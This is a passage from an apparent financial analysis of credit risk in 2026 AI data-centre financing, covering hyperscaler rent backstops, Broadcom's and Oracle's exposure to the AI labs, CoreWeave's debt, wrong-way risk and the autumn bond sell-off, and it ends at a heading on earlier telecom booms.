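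Alphabet's operations generated $127.1 billion of cash in those nine months, so the full $98.5 billion is about seven months of operating cash flow. Alphabet would also be unlikely to pay it all at once, since the backstops cover rent over terms of up to 15 years. Suppose Anthropic failed, every tenant with a signed backstop stopped paying, and the $48.0 billion fell due evenly over ten years. Alphabet would owe $4.8 billion a year on the backstops and lose an average of $16.5 billion a year in minimum spending by Anthropic. Even if Alphabet saved nothing by no longer serving Anthropic, the total would be about 13% of its operating cash flow.

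But Alphabet is already spending all of that cash. It spent $132.0 billion on buildings and equipment over the same nine months, slightly more than its operations brought in. It also has $130.5 billion of leases that have not started and $924.4 billion of purchase commitments. The purchase commitments, which cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, equal nearly 22 months of Alphabet's revenue and are more than nine times as large as the guarantees. If AI demand fell, Alphabet would probably have more trouble paying for its own orders than paying the rent it has guaranteed for other companies.

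Alphabet's reported profit depends on Anthropic more than its cash does. Its record second-quarter profit came largely from paper gains on its stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*). In the third quarter, a net loss on shares it owns reduced its net income by $6.7 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls*). Neither result should matter much to a creditor, since Alphabet cannot pay rent with a paper gain unless it sells the shares, and Anthropic's shares would be worth least if the lab were failing.

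Alphabet is counting on revenue from Crux AI, a company whose landlords want Alphabet to guarantee the rent. Crux AI is a compute venture with Blackstone in which Alphabet owns a minority stake. It accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog, and Alphabet has set aside $10.0 billion of its future backstops for it.

**Amazon** is spending more cash than its business brings in. Its free cash flow, the cash left after spending on buildings and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* (Parekh, 2026). It has also signed about $165 billion of leases that have not started. If those leases lasted ten years, the rent would average about $16.5 billion a year. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made about $18 billion of operating income in the third quarter alone.

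Amazon would also lose money on its loans to Anthropic and its shares in the lab. Zinner describes $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that did not convert into shares because conversion would have put Amazon over its ownership limit. If Amazon still owes Anthropic payments when these loans mature, it can deduct what Anthropic owes from those payments and so recover some of its money without waiting for cash.

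### What does the borrowing look like in total?

Brill estimates that the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly operating earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) have risen by $323 billion. The extra debt is a little more than one year of the extra earnings, which is modest for profitable companies.

The comparison makes the companies look stronger than they are, though, because these earnings leave out the cost of new buildings and chips. Brill expects the group's free cash flow to bottom out near minus $200 billion in 2027 and become positive again by 2029. That shortfall is close to the total value of the bonds the five companies sold in 2026 up to late November. Brill also notes that they raise a lot more through SPVs and other off-balance-sheet arrangements.

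The recovery depends on operating earnings growing as forecast, by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double them. Some of that growth has to come from the backlog, and so from the labs. If the labs paid $60 billion less than expected in 2027 and the hyperscalers did not cut their spending, the gap would be about $260 billion instead of $200 billion. The four largest could borrow that, though perhaps at a higher rate. They could also slow construction if their contracts allowed it.

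Shareholders are already pressing the cloud companies to spend less. Parekh reports that Alphabet lost about half a trillion dollars of market value after its third-quarter results because of how fast it was spending its cash. A bondholder might welcome that pressure, because lower spending leaves more money for existing debts, but the developer of the next data centre would not, nor would anyone who has lent to it in the hope of a hyperscaler tenant.

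### Broadcom

Broadcom is financially strong, but its guarantees are large for its size. The two for Anthropic's chips total up to $72.5 billion, almost two years of its semiconductor operating income at the rate of the quarter to May 2026. Alphabet could cover all its backstops and power guarantees with seven months of cash flow.

Anthropic's $42 billion of convertible notes increase Broadcom's exposure, because Broadcom accepts them in place of cash rent. In a bad year, Broadcom could therefore collect much less cash from Anthropic and accumulate Anthropic's debt instead. Rijo reports that notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of the usual 9%.

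Broadcom has other chip customers, and a software business that sells far less to the labs. It could also recover some money from the racks after a default, so a failure by Anthropic alone probably wouldn't stop it paying. A fall in orders from every lab at once would be much more serious, because Broadcom expects $115 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year.

### Oracle and the Michigan bonds

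Oracle has a profitable older business in databases and business software, but its plans for AI are much larger. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Oracle's backlog is 9.9 times its revenue of $67.4 billion in the last financial year. If OpenAI's $300 billion contract were spread evenly over five years, it would bring in $60 billion a year, almost as much as Oracle's revenue last year and more than OpenAI's current annualised revenue.

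The Michigan campus shows how this dependence can affect bondholders. The campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, but the $14 billion of notes depend on rent that Oracle would still owe if OpenAI failed.

With an average coverage ratio of 1.13, the SPV's income could fall by only about 12% before it no longer covered the debt payments. The notes are therefore about as safe as Oracle's own debt. KBRA's preliminary BBB rating is two steps above junk, the same level as Oracle's rating in early 2026. Bondholders also have the building as security, but if OpenAI failed, Oracle would be looking for new users at several huge sites at the same time, so it would be a bad time to sell or rent out the building.

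Sceptics doubt both that OpenAI can pay and that Oracle can finish the sites on time. Zitron argues in *Concentration Risk* (2026) that the whole AI industry relies too heavily on a few customers and that the companies' finances and demand do not make sense. Zitron wrote in September, citing people with direct knowledge of the site, that at most four of the eight buildings at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, were working, although construction had begun in 2024. The sources are anonymous and Zitron sells a newsletter that is strongly critical of AI companies, but the number of working buildings matters because a cloud company cannot normally charge for capacity it has not delivered.

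In November, Oracle responded to doubts about its funding. It raised about $9.9 billion from new shares and $10.0 billion from notes with coupons between 7% and 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). On November 20, it announced that it had secured all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract, that Abilene was nearly complete, and that its next large Texas site had all its permits. Dina reports that Oracle called any media reports to the contrary "incorrect and wrong" but did not name any.

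Oracle's statement about Abilene came ten weeks after Zitron's, so both could be true. The funding claim is also plausible, but it only concerns whether Oracle can build. A bondholder can't tell from it whether OpenAI will pay once the buildings are finished.

Oracle's funding plan depends partly on other companies. Oracle says it will raise only $20 billion from investors for its 2027 to 2030 financial years, apart from replacing old debt. It can raise so little because it expects suppliers to lend it money and customers to bring their own hardware or pay in advance. If OpenAI is one of those customers, Oracle needs some of OpenAI's money before the capacity opens, while OpenAI is struggling to complete a funding round.

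Oracle expects positive free cash flow from the second half of its 2028 financial year, and at least $30 billion of it the following year. If the OpenAI contract is worth $60 billion a year and OpenAI paid only half, Oracle would lose $30 billion of revenue a year. Most of its rent and interest would stay the same, so nearly all the expected free cash flow could disappear.

Oracle would have some ways to recover. The rest of its backlog is about $364 billion, more than five years of its current revenue. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more compute, and Oracle could rent them the space. Oracle would have far fewer options if businesses were spending less on AI altogether. Its creditors therefore have more reason to worry about total demand for AI than about which lab is ahead.

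Oracle may also be able to get out of some of its own leases. It sent Blue Owl a force majeure notice over a data centre in New Mexico, according to *CoreWeave investor explains* (Edwards, 2026). The worry was that the site would not be ready in 2028 as planned. A force majeure clause excuses a party when events outside anyone's control prevent a contract from going ahead. Such clauses help Oracle's bondholders and hurt the site's lenders.

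### CoreWeave

CoreWeave's debt is very large for a company of its size. Sirois (2026), in *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*, reports these figures for the third quarter of 2026:

| | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year |
| Net interest expense | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Debt | $41.6 billion |
| Cash | $4.12 billion |
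| Backlog | About $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave's interest expense was 23% of its revenue. Its adjusted operating income was about $366 million, or 10% of revenue, which was less than half of its interest expense. It can keep operating because it is growing and lenders and customers keep supplying cash.

CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Even if it had no other expenses, a full year of revenue at the third-quarter pace would fall more than $22 billion short. Octus's estimate of over $400 billion for the seven largest junk-rated and unrated borrowers suggests that CoreWeave will have to compete for funding. The research firm Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030 because their revenue won't cover their costs. Stronger companies might buy some of them, which could be good for their lenders.

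CoreWeave's managers say they can fill the gap. The chief financial officer told analysts that the company would not sell unsecured bonds at current yields and did not need to. It expects about $9 billion of deposits and advance payments from customers within three months, and the parent company plans to raise less than $5 billion through 2027. Most of the remaining money presumably has to come from loans to CoreWeave's subsidiaries, secured on chips and customer contracts. Those lenders get first claim on the best assets, which leaves less for holders of the parent's unsecured bonds.

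#### Who stands behind CoreWeave's contracts?

The main defence of CoreWeave is that its customers have already promised to pay. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, which owns shares in CoreWeave, told Edwards that the company's backlog consists of take-or-pay contracts with "extremely high-credit-worthy customers". Microsoft is one of the largest customers, and Schlossman considers it highly unlikely to go bankrupt.

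This is a fairly strong argument about the risk from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave are worth up to $22.4 billion, or 17% of the backlog, and OpenAI may never spend the full amount. Meta's contract is worth about four times CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, and Jane Street, a trading firm, has one worth slightly more than a year's revenue. If OpenAI disappeared, Meta and Jane Street would still have to pay for the capacity CoreWeave delivered.

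CoreWeave relies on very few customers. Its top three supplied 72% of second-quarter revenue, and the largest supplied 30% of third-quarter revenue (Sean, 2026, *Customer Concentration, Explained*). CoreWeave's filing identifies the largest customer only by a letter, so outsiders can't be sure who it is. Even a customer that would never go bankrupt can refuse to pay if CoreWeave delivers late or its service fails.

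Another weakness is how late the revenue arrives. At the end of June, CoreWeave had $103.7 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and expected to earn 41% of it, about $42.5 billion, by the end of 2028. It already owed $51.9 billion in June, made up of $35.6 billion of debt and $16.3 billion on leases. CoreWeave doesn't have to repay all of this by 2028, but it has to pay for power, staff and interest out of the same revenue. Its creditors therefore depend on contracts that run well beyond 2028, and on new ones.

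Some existing contracts end much sooner. More than 130,000 of CoreWeave's chips come off contract in 2027, and management says renewing them could add nearly $4 billion a year. The market was very favourable in late 2026. CoreWeave said it had ten times as much qualified demand as capacity through the end of 2027, and it raised its prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter.

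If rents halved before those renewals, CoreWeave would receive about $2 billion a year less than it hoped, or around 60% of a year's interest at the third-quarter rate. The price of its expiring contracts depends on OpenAI and Anthropic much more than its customer list suggests, because their demand helps keep compute scarce even when they aren't the customers. If a lab failed, it would stop buying, and other companies might try to rent out the capacity it left behind.

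Nebius, another neocloud, has reduced this danger by collecting more money from customers in advance. Its chief executive said that prepayments on the agreements it signed in the third quarter more than covered the cost of the equipment needed to fulfil them. Once customers have paid for the chips, Nebius has less debt to repay if rents fall. Its operating cash flow was still negative in the quarter, and its largest customer supplied 33% of revenue.

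Some suppliers are at a much earlier stage than CoreWeave. Nscale had $103.4 billion of contracts in August, but only $2.6 billion was active, and its 2025 revenue was $33 million. Anthropic accounts for up to $44.6 billion of those contracts. SB Energy, a SoftBank company that is building data centres for OpenAI, reported a backlog of about $439 billion and expected to earn only around $1 billion of it within two years. Cape Fear Advisors note that such ratios are normal for a company that has signed contracts but not yet built much. A lender to either company still relies on one or two customers wanting the capacity several years from now.

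### Wrong-way risk

Wrong-way risk is the risk that a guarantor weakens in the same events that cause its guarantee to be called. A home insurer carries this risk if it has covered every house on the same flood plain. It may look healthy in dry years, but a flood could bankrupt it when homeowners need to claim.

Suppose an SPV owes $100 and its tenant has a 10% chance of failing. If the tenant fails and nobody else pays, lenders recover $40 from the building and lose $60. A guarantor promises to cover the whole loss, but itself has a 5% chance of failing.

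Suppose the tenant has a 10% chance of failing and the guarantor a 5% chance. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.5% (10% × 5%). But if the guarantor sells mainly to AI companies, whatever ruins the tenant may also ruin the guarantor. If the guarantor fails in 40% of the cases where the tenant does, the chance that both fail is 4% (10% × 40%).

| | Chance that lenders lose money | Expected loss on $100 |
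|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 10% | $6.00 |
| Guarantor unrelated to the tenant | 0.5% | $0.30 |
| Guarantor that tends to fail with the tenant | 4% | $2.40 |

The guarantee is still useful in the last case, but the expected loss is eight times as high as with an unrelated guarantor. A lender who looked only at the guarantor's credit rating might miss this difference, because the guarantor's own chance of failure can be 5% in both cases.

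The building may lose value in the same events. If lenders recovered only $20 after a general collapse in AI demand, the expected loss in the last case would rise to $3.20.

Alphabet is close to the unrelated guarantor, since most of its revenue would survive a lab's failure. Broadcom is somewhere in between. Suppose Anthropic failed, other labs cut their orders, and Broadcom's operating income from semiconductors fell by half. Its maximum guarantees would rise from about two years of that income to nearly four. Broadcom could probably still pay, especially if the racks sold for a reasonable price, but lenders would be relying on its guarantees in the worst year its chip business had ever had.

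Oracle creates a similar risk as a tenant. Bondholders in the Michigan data centre rely on Oracle's promise to pay rent whatever happens to OpenAI, but that promise would be weakest if OpenAI stopped paying Oracle.

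## What do bond prices say about dependence on the labs?

Investors charge AI borrowers more when repayment depends on a weak tenant, a junior claim or an unfinished building. During 2026 they also began to charge more for Oracle's and Broadcom's credit risk, which fits with worries about the labs. Doubts about OpenAI and Anthropic explain only part of that autumn's fall in data-centre bond prices. Rising interest rates, a retreat from weak borrowers of every kind and a very large amount of new debt probably explain more.

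### From a spread to a chance of default

Suppose a borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting within a year, and lenders would then lose 60% of their money. On a loan of $100, the expected loss is $3, so lenders need about 3 percentage points of extra yield to do as well as they would with a government bond. Running the calculation backwards turns a spread into a rough chance of default:

**Implied yearly chance of default ≈ spread ÷ share of the money lost in a default**

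The formula also works for credit-default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, with the swap's yearly price in place of the spread. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reports that a five-year swap on CoreWeave's debt cost around 547 basis points a year at the end of June and almost 881 on October 12. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, the implied chance of default rose from 9% a year to 15%, or from about 38% to 55% over five years.

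Default rates implied by bond spreads are usually too high as forecasts, because investors want to be paid for taking risk as well as for the losses they expect. The average US junk bond had a spread of 3.16 percentage points in mid-October, which implies defaults of about 5.3% a year. JPMorgan forecast a junk-bond default rate of 2.75% for 2027, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ.

The implied chance of default also depends heavily on the assumed loss. If lenders could recover three quarters of their money by selling a building, a 3-point spread would imply a 12% chance of default instead of 5%. So a project bond and an unsecured CoreWeave bond can have the same spread even if investors think one is much more likely to default than the other.

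Spreads also move for reasons unrelated to default:

- **Liquidity.** If few people trade a bond, its holder may have to accept a poor price to sell it quickly, and wants a higher yield in return.
- **Supply.** Many funds limit how much they lend to one company or industry. A borrower that keeps coming back has to pay more to attract new buyers.
- **Interest rates.** When government yields rise, other yields generally rise too, but spreads can go either way.

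Two note sales by QTS, a data-centre developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, show why the last of these is worth separating from the others. In March 2026 QTS sold five-year notes at 195 basis points over their benchmark, and in June it opened a similar sale at 160. The total yield at the June opening price was still 40 basis points higher than in March, because the benchmark had risen by 75 basis points in between, according to GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign* (2026).

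### How much was Broadcom's support worth?

The first SPV to lease chips to Anthropic pays 5.75% on its Broadcom-backed A2 notes and 8.5% on its unsupported B notes, although both depend on the same rent. The 2.75-point difference comes to $660 million a year on the $24 billion of A2 notes, but this is not necessarily the value of Broadcom's promise.

Broadcom's backstop is probably worth much less than 2.75 points, because the B lenders also rank behind the A2 lenders. Even without the backstop, the A2 lenders would have the first claim on the chips and would accept a lower rate than the B lenders. The 2.75-point gap reflects both the backstop and this difference in rank, so it is an upper bound on the backstop's value.

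The backstop's true value might be well below the bound. Suppose investors expect to lose 75% of the B notes if Anthropic defaults, and nothing on the A2 notes. The 2.75-point gap then implies a default chance of about 3.7% a year (2.75 ÷ 0.75). If the A2 lenders would lose 20% in a default without Broadcom's backstop, they would want about 0.7 points more (3.7% × 20%), so the backstop would be worth about a quarter of the gap. If they would lose 50%, it would be worth about 1.8 points.

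Some of the gap may also reflect how the SPV sold the debt. 张 reports in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* that some bidders could not see Anthropic's accounts and that the B notes sold for 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. That discount would raise their yield to as much as 9% and the gap to about 3.3 points. However, Communications Today reports that the B notes sold at full price.

The bound is also slightly uncertain, because the B lenders might benefit indirectly from Broadcom's support. Without Broadcom in the deal, both the B notes and an unsupported A2 note might have had to pay more than 8.5%.

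In the same month, CoreWeave's swaps implied a 9% yearly chance of default, so lenders apparently considered Anthropic the safer payer. This holds even when the B notes' whole spread over Treasuries (US government bonds) is counted. The A1 notes paid 1 percentage point over Treasuries. If the A2 notes paid about the same, the B notes paid about 3.75 points over Treasuries, which implies a 5% yearly chance of default.

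### Why did a Microsoft data centre's bond lose value?

In April 2026, QTS sold a $4.6 billion bond for a data centre in Fayetteville, Georgia, where Microsoft is a tenant. Bloomberg (2026) reported orders of about $12.5 billion at their peak and a final spread of 137.5 basis points. By June the spread had widened to about 170 basis points. A widening of that size lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 2.4%, or $110 million across the whole issue.

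Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, so fear that it would stop paying rent is an unlikely cause. Moody's rated the bond Baa2, only two steps above junk. The bond's structure explains much of the difference between the two ratings. The law firm Paul Hastings (2026) describes it as a non-recourse bond on a single asset, so lenders have no claim on QTS's other property. The bond also repays no principal before its tenth year, according to Proximo's *Blackstone's QTS launches Fayetteville bond refinancing* (2026), so lenders have to rely on refinancing.

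But the structure was the same in June as in April, so it can't fully explain why the spread widened. GlobalCapital attributes the higher cost of QTS's later deals to supply. QTS had told investors that it needed to raise $40 billion in 2026, and was selling several kinds of debt in quick succession. Investors repeatedly told GlobalCapital that famous tenants were not a good enough reason to keep buying. When QTS sold $1.26 billion of mortgage-backed bonds in June, it had to pay 40 to 100 basis points more than it had first proposed.

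The bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus trade at about the level of Meta's own corporate bonds, Wallstreetcn reports, because Meta guarantees the value of the campus as well as paying the rent. At Fayetteville, investors have a strong tenant in Microsoft but no comparable promise to cover the debt if it leaves.

QTS's borrowing costs then rose much further. In August, it sold $3.9 billion of five-year bonds for another Microsoft-linked site in Georgia, at a yield of 7.23%. GlobalCapital's *Data center ABS may not be easy as first thought* (2026) calls this a "junk-like yield" for an investment-grade bond. The April bond had a coupon of 5.7%, even though it lasts twice as long.

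Orders for the August bond reached about $23 billion, nearly six times the amount on sale, compared with an average of 3.8 times for investment-grade bonds that year. These figures come from 鲍's *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*. The high yield attracted the buyers, and their competition reduced it by only 0.4 percentage points. In November, QTS tried to borrow about $800 million but raised only around 40% of it, according to East Money, a Chinese financial site.

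### Strong tenants and weak ones

The next table compares bonds for six data-centre financings in 2026. The two Nvidia figures come from a Bloomberg story in Treasury & Risk, and the June figure comes from Stan (2026), *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*.

| Sale | Main tenant | Grade | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Nevada | Nvidia (expected) | Junk | 5.9% |
| April, Georgia | Microsoft | Investment grade | 5.7% |
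| April, Nevada, same project as in February | Nvidia (expected) | Junk | 6.74% |
| June, North Dakota | CoreWeave | Junk | 7% |
| August, Georgia | Microsoft | Investment grade | 7.23% |
| September, Virginia (Digital Drive) | CoreWeave | Junk | 9.25% |

The tenant clearly affects what a bond pays. The last two bonds both run for five years, and the one that depends on CoreWeave pays 2 percentage points more than the one linked to Microsoft. If lenders would lose 60% in a default on either bond, that gap equates to an extra 3.4 percentage points of default risk a year. But the bonds were sold about a month apart, while rates and sentiment were getting worse, so the tenant may account for slightly less than 2 points.

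The date of the sale mattered about as much. A building for Microsoft cost more to finance in August than one for CoreWeave had in June, though nobody thinks Microsoft had become the riskier tenant. The developers in Nevada paid 0.84 points more in April than in February for the same project and the same expected tenant. These changes are hard to explain by the tenants' credit, and none of the tenants is a lab.

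A strong tenant can also reassure bond buyers less when the developer is weak. White & Case say that buyers of junk bonds are in effect judging the tenant's credit. But CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Meta will probably owe no rent until CleanSpark delivers the building.

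### The sell-off in autumn 2026

In June, CoreWeave's credit seemed to be improving. Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for its North Dakota campus, down from 10% in November 2025. The average data-centre junk bond traded at 101 cents on the dollar.

By September, a developer with CoreWeave as its tenant had to pay 9.25% to borrow. CoreWeave's own bonds fell much further than the average data-centre junk bond. On October 14, the $2.75 billion of notes it had sold in April at 9.75% traded at 81 cents on the dollar, yielding more than 15%. The average data-centre junk bond fell to about 95 cents that week, while the price of credit-default swaps on CoreWeave's debt passed 1,000 basis points, according to EconoTimes. CoreWeave told MarketWatch that it was confident in its funding and that its backlog "more than supports" its debts.

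New deals became scarce. In a mid-October note summarised by Wallstreetcn, Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs, said that no AI borrower had sold a bond of more than $3 billion in September or October, the first such two-month gap since the building boom began. Volta Infrastructure, an AI cloud start-up, got a $5 billion loan only after its lenders changed the terms and raised the yield above 11%. Morgan Stanley roughly doubled the yield on about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre and still found few buyers (董, 2026, *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！博通CEO"亲自下场"，华尔街紧盯明年Q1"巨债发行"*).

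Junk-rated borrowers had raised $37 billion for US data centres by late October, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026). The Next Web put the mid-year total at about $30 billion. If both counts cover the same bonds, these borrowers raised only about $7 billion in the four months after mid-year, down from about $30 billion in the first six months.

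Investment-grade bonds hardly reacted at first. Their average spread widened by 1 basis point between August 15 and October 15. Papai found that in September the spread made up less than 13% of their total yield, a record low. For a bond yielding 6%, that is a spread of less than 78 basis points.

This calm ended when the hyperscalers began selling bonds again. From October 29, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle sold $67 billion in about a week, including Microsoft's first dollar bonds since 2017. By November 4, the average investment-grade spread was within 4 basis points of its March high of 93, according to Wallstreetcn's coverage of a Goldman Sachs report by Amanda Lynam.

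Brill's late-November article still puts the spread in the high 70s and lists no Microsoft bonds, but its figures seem to predate that week. Goldman's 2026 total for the five companies is $296 billion, exactly $67 billion more than Brill's.

CoreWeave had not recovered by mid-November, when a bond it had sold in June with a 9.625% coupon was yielding almost 15%.

### Were investors worried about the labs or about the debt?

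If doubts about the labs' revenue caused the sell-off, prices should have fallen on bad news about the labs. The table lists the main price moves alongside what investors were learning at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Prices | News |
|---|---|---|
| April 28 | CoreWeave's new notes fall to 98.6 cents; Oracle's swaps rise to about 177 basis points | OpenAI has missed its targets for users and sales |
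| June | A CoreWeave site borrows at 7% | Anthropic has recently raised $65 billion |
| September | A CoreWeave site borrows at 9.25% | The Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023 |
| October 14 | CoreWeave's April notes fall to 81 cents | Inflation is higher than expected; ten-year Treasuries yield 5.19% |
| October 29 to November 4 | Investment-grade spreads approach their March high | Hyperscalers sell $67 billion of bonds; Anthropic reports slower growth; Democrats win the midterm elections |
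| Mid-November | A CoreWeave bond yields almost 15% | Traders expect another rate rise in December |

The clearest case of news about a lab moving prices came on April 28. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring Global Investments, said, "When OpenAI misses numbers, the market immediately questions AI capex payback." Prices fell for the debt a worried investor would sell first, which was that of Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank. SoftBank was trying to borrow against its OpenAI shares. But the moves were small. Oracle's swaps rose by at most 7 basis points, and the bonds for its Michigan campus barely changed. Six weeks later, investors were lending to a CoreWeave project at 7%.

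The timing in October fits less well. On October 1, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) described a warning in Anthropic's filing that the loan could create conflicts of interest. The warning might have worried lenders about how closely the two companies were tied, but it did not concern weak sales, and both labs' revenue had just grown by nearly 50% in a quarter. MarketWatch's account of October 14 mentions neither lab. The investors it quotes worried that CoreWeave had borrowed too much too quickly and might run out of lenders.

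The dates alone can't rule out doubts about the labs as a cause of the fall in CoreWeave's bonds. The bonds fell before the reports of OpenAI's flat autumn revenue appeared, but investors may have been anticipating bad news. Some computing shares also dropped after the Financial Times report on OpenAI's revenue.

Credit-default swaps on two investment-grade companies provide stronger evidence for those doubts. In October, Oracle's swap spread reached a record 261 basis points and Broadcom's a record 136, while the average investment-grade spread was almost unchanged. Assuming a 60% loss in a default, Oracle's spread implied a 4.4% annual chance of default, up from 3.0% in late April. Both companies are heavily exposed to a lab, Oracle to OpenAI and Broadcom to Anthropic. But they were also preparing to borrow or support much more debt, so the expected supply of debt may have contributed to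 the wider spreads.

In Papai's figures for the investment-grade market, removing nine AI companies, including Oracle, Broadcom, Nvidia and the four largest hyperscalers, lowers the average spread by 2 to 2.5 basis points. The nine make up a little over 6% of the market, so their spreads must have been roughly 30 to 40 basis points wider than everyone else's. A year earlier, they were at least 12 basis points narrower. Since the group includes companies that could easily repay their debt without the labs' revenue, investors seem to have changed their view of AI borrowing in general.

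Rising interest rates directly explain only a small part of the fall in CoreWeave's bond prices. The coupon and spread on the Fayetteville bond imply that ten-year Treasuries yielded about 4.3% in early April, so their yield had risen by about 0.9 points by October 14. The yield on CoreWeave's April notes rose by more than 5 points. Higher rates also add little at first to the cost of CoreWeave's floating-rate debt. On a $2.6 billion loan that it has arranged, a quarter-point increase adds $6.5 million a year, or about 0.2% of the company's present interest bill.

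The indirect effect is probably larger, because a company that has to keep borrowing is much more vulnerable when new debt is expensive. David Royal, the investment chief at the financial company Thrivent, pointed out that many of these companies have short-term debt and "can't refinance it at 15%".

Investors were treating other weak borrowers the same way. Between early May and mid-October, the average spread on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk scale, rose by 3.6 points. The price of CoreWeave's swaps rose by 3.3 points between the end of June and October 12. CoreWeave has a higher rating, but Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, said its bonds were trading more like CCC debt. A general retreat from weak borrowers could therefore account for most of CoreWeave's fall, even if investors had not changed their minds about OpenAI or Anthropic.

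The supply of debt best explains why strong borrowers paid more to borrow. In early November, AI companies had to offer yields about 18 basis points above those on their existing bonds to sell new ones. Other investment-grade companies offered less than 7 basis points extra, and AI companies had averaged 8 since the start of 2025. Amazon and Microsoft could repay their bonds without the labs' revenue, so investors probably wanted the extra yield because of the amount of debt. Lynam expects the five hyperscalers to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, and AI projects to sell about $300 billion more.

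Papai found a similar pattern over a longer period. Spreads on AI debt widened noticeably at the start of each wave of new bonds and narrowed in quiet months such as May and September. EconoTimes reports that some CoreWeave investors worried more about how much the company would borrow in the next 18 months than about a sudden change in its credit quality.

The effect of bond supply on prices is hard to separate completely from doubts about the labs, because the labs' contracts are one of the main reasons the cloud companies are borrowing. Investors would presumably buy another $100 billion of bonds more readily if they were certain that OpenAI and Anthropic would pay. Bond prices in the first week of November are especially hard to interpret, because the hyperscalers' bonds, Anthropic's results and the elections all came within a few days.

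According to 董, some of the banks behind Anthropic's $63 billion chip financing considered leaving in October because of rising rates and growing risk in the AI market, but stayed after Broadcom agreed to a higher interest rate and better protection against losses. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of the Broadcom-supported debt as bonds in early 2027. Wallstreetcn reported that they might hold back the junior debt, which Broadcom does not support, until after Anthropic's flotation, when buyers could study its accounts. If investors then demand much higher yields on the junior debt but not on the supported bonds, the likely reason will be doubts about Anthropic. If they demand higher yields on both, the cause could be too much debt or less confidence in Broadcom.

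## What happened to lenders in earlier debt-funded building booms?

When US telecommunications companies defaulted in 2002, their bonds were worth about 16 cents on the dollar, even though internet traffic kept growing and the cables are still in use. Lenders to independent power plants went through a bust at almost the same time, and many did much better. Some got all their money back even after the company that had promised to pay for the plant went bankrupt, because a utility wanted to buy the plant and the debt was small enough for the sale to cover it.

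### Why do building booms overshoot?

The borrowing that unsettled bond investors in autumn 2026 pays for new data centres, which will compete with existing ones for tenants. In a capital cycle, high returns attract investment, excess capacity lowers returns, and capital withdraws until returns recover. *Capital Returns* (Chancellor, 2016) collects reports in which the fund manager Marathon Asset Management used this idea to choose shares.

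Chancellor explains the cycle through an imaginary widget maker. The company earns high returns, expects strong demand, and decides to expand capacity by half over three years. Its share price rises on the news, and the bank that raises the money earns a fee. But its competitors are expanding too. Five years later there are too many widgets, and the company's profits have collapsed.

Long building times make the overshoot worse. Suppose tenants need another 100 megawatts of data centres, which take two years to build. Rents rise, and five developers each start a 40-megawatt building. Together these will supply twice what tenants need, but rents stay high because none has opened yet, so three more developers start buildings of the same size a year later. Even if tenants need 200 megawatts by the time all eight buildings open, more than a third of the 320 megawatts will be empty. Economists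 call this instability the cobweb effect.

In shipping, daily rates for one common size of cargo ship rose tenfold between 2001 and 2007, then fell by 90%. A new ship can take three years to arrive, so shipyards went on delivering ships ordered during the boom after rates fell. The world's dry bulk fleet doubled between 2004 and 2009.

Chancellor argues that investors should pay more attention to supply. Demand forecasts have a wide margin of error and tend to be too optimistic in good times. Supply changes more slowly, and investors can count the ships on order or the buildings under construction. The investment website GuruFocus adds, in a discussion of the book, that capital spending is easier to forecast than revenue.

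House prices in the 2000s show why supply matters. Britain and Australia had price bubbles similar to the one in the United States, but strict building rules kept developers from building many more homes, and both markets recovered quickly after the financial crisis. Developers in the United States had built up a stock of unsold new homes equal to about five years of demand from new households.

The evidence for the theory is decent but not conclusive. Chancellor cites research showing that companies whose assets grew fastest later had the lowest shareholder returns, an effect that lasted up to five years. But he admits leaving out the Marathon reports that turned out to be wrong, so the book makes the method look more reliable than it was.

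AI companies may have an extra reason to overbuild. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, this leads each company to invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

However, the theory is mainly about shareholders. A creditor can be repaid even if returns are disappointing, as long as the income covers the debt. So a creditor also needs to know who has promised to pay and what the asset would be worth without them.

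### Telecommunications: the demand came, but too late for the bondholders

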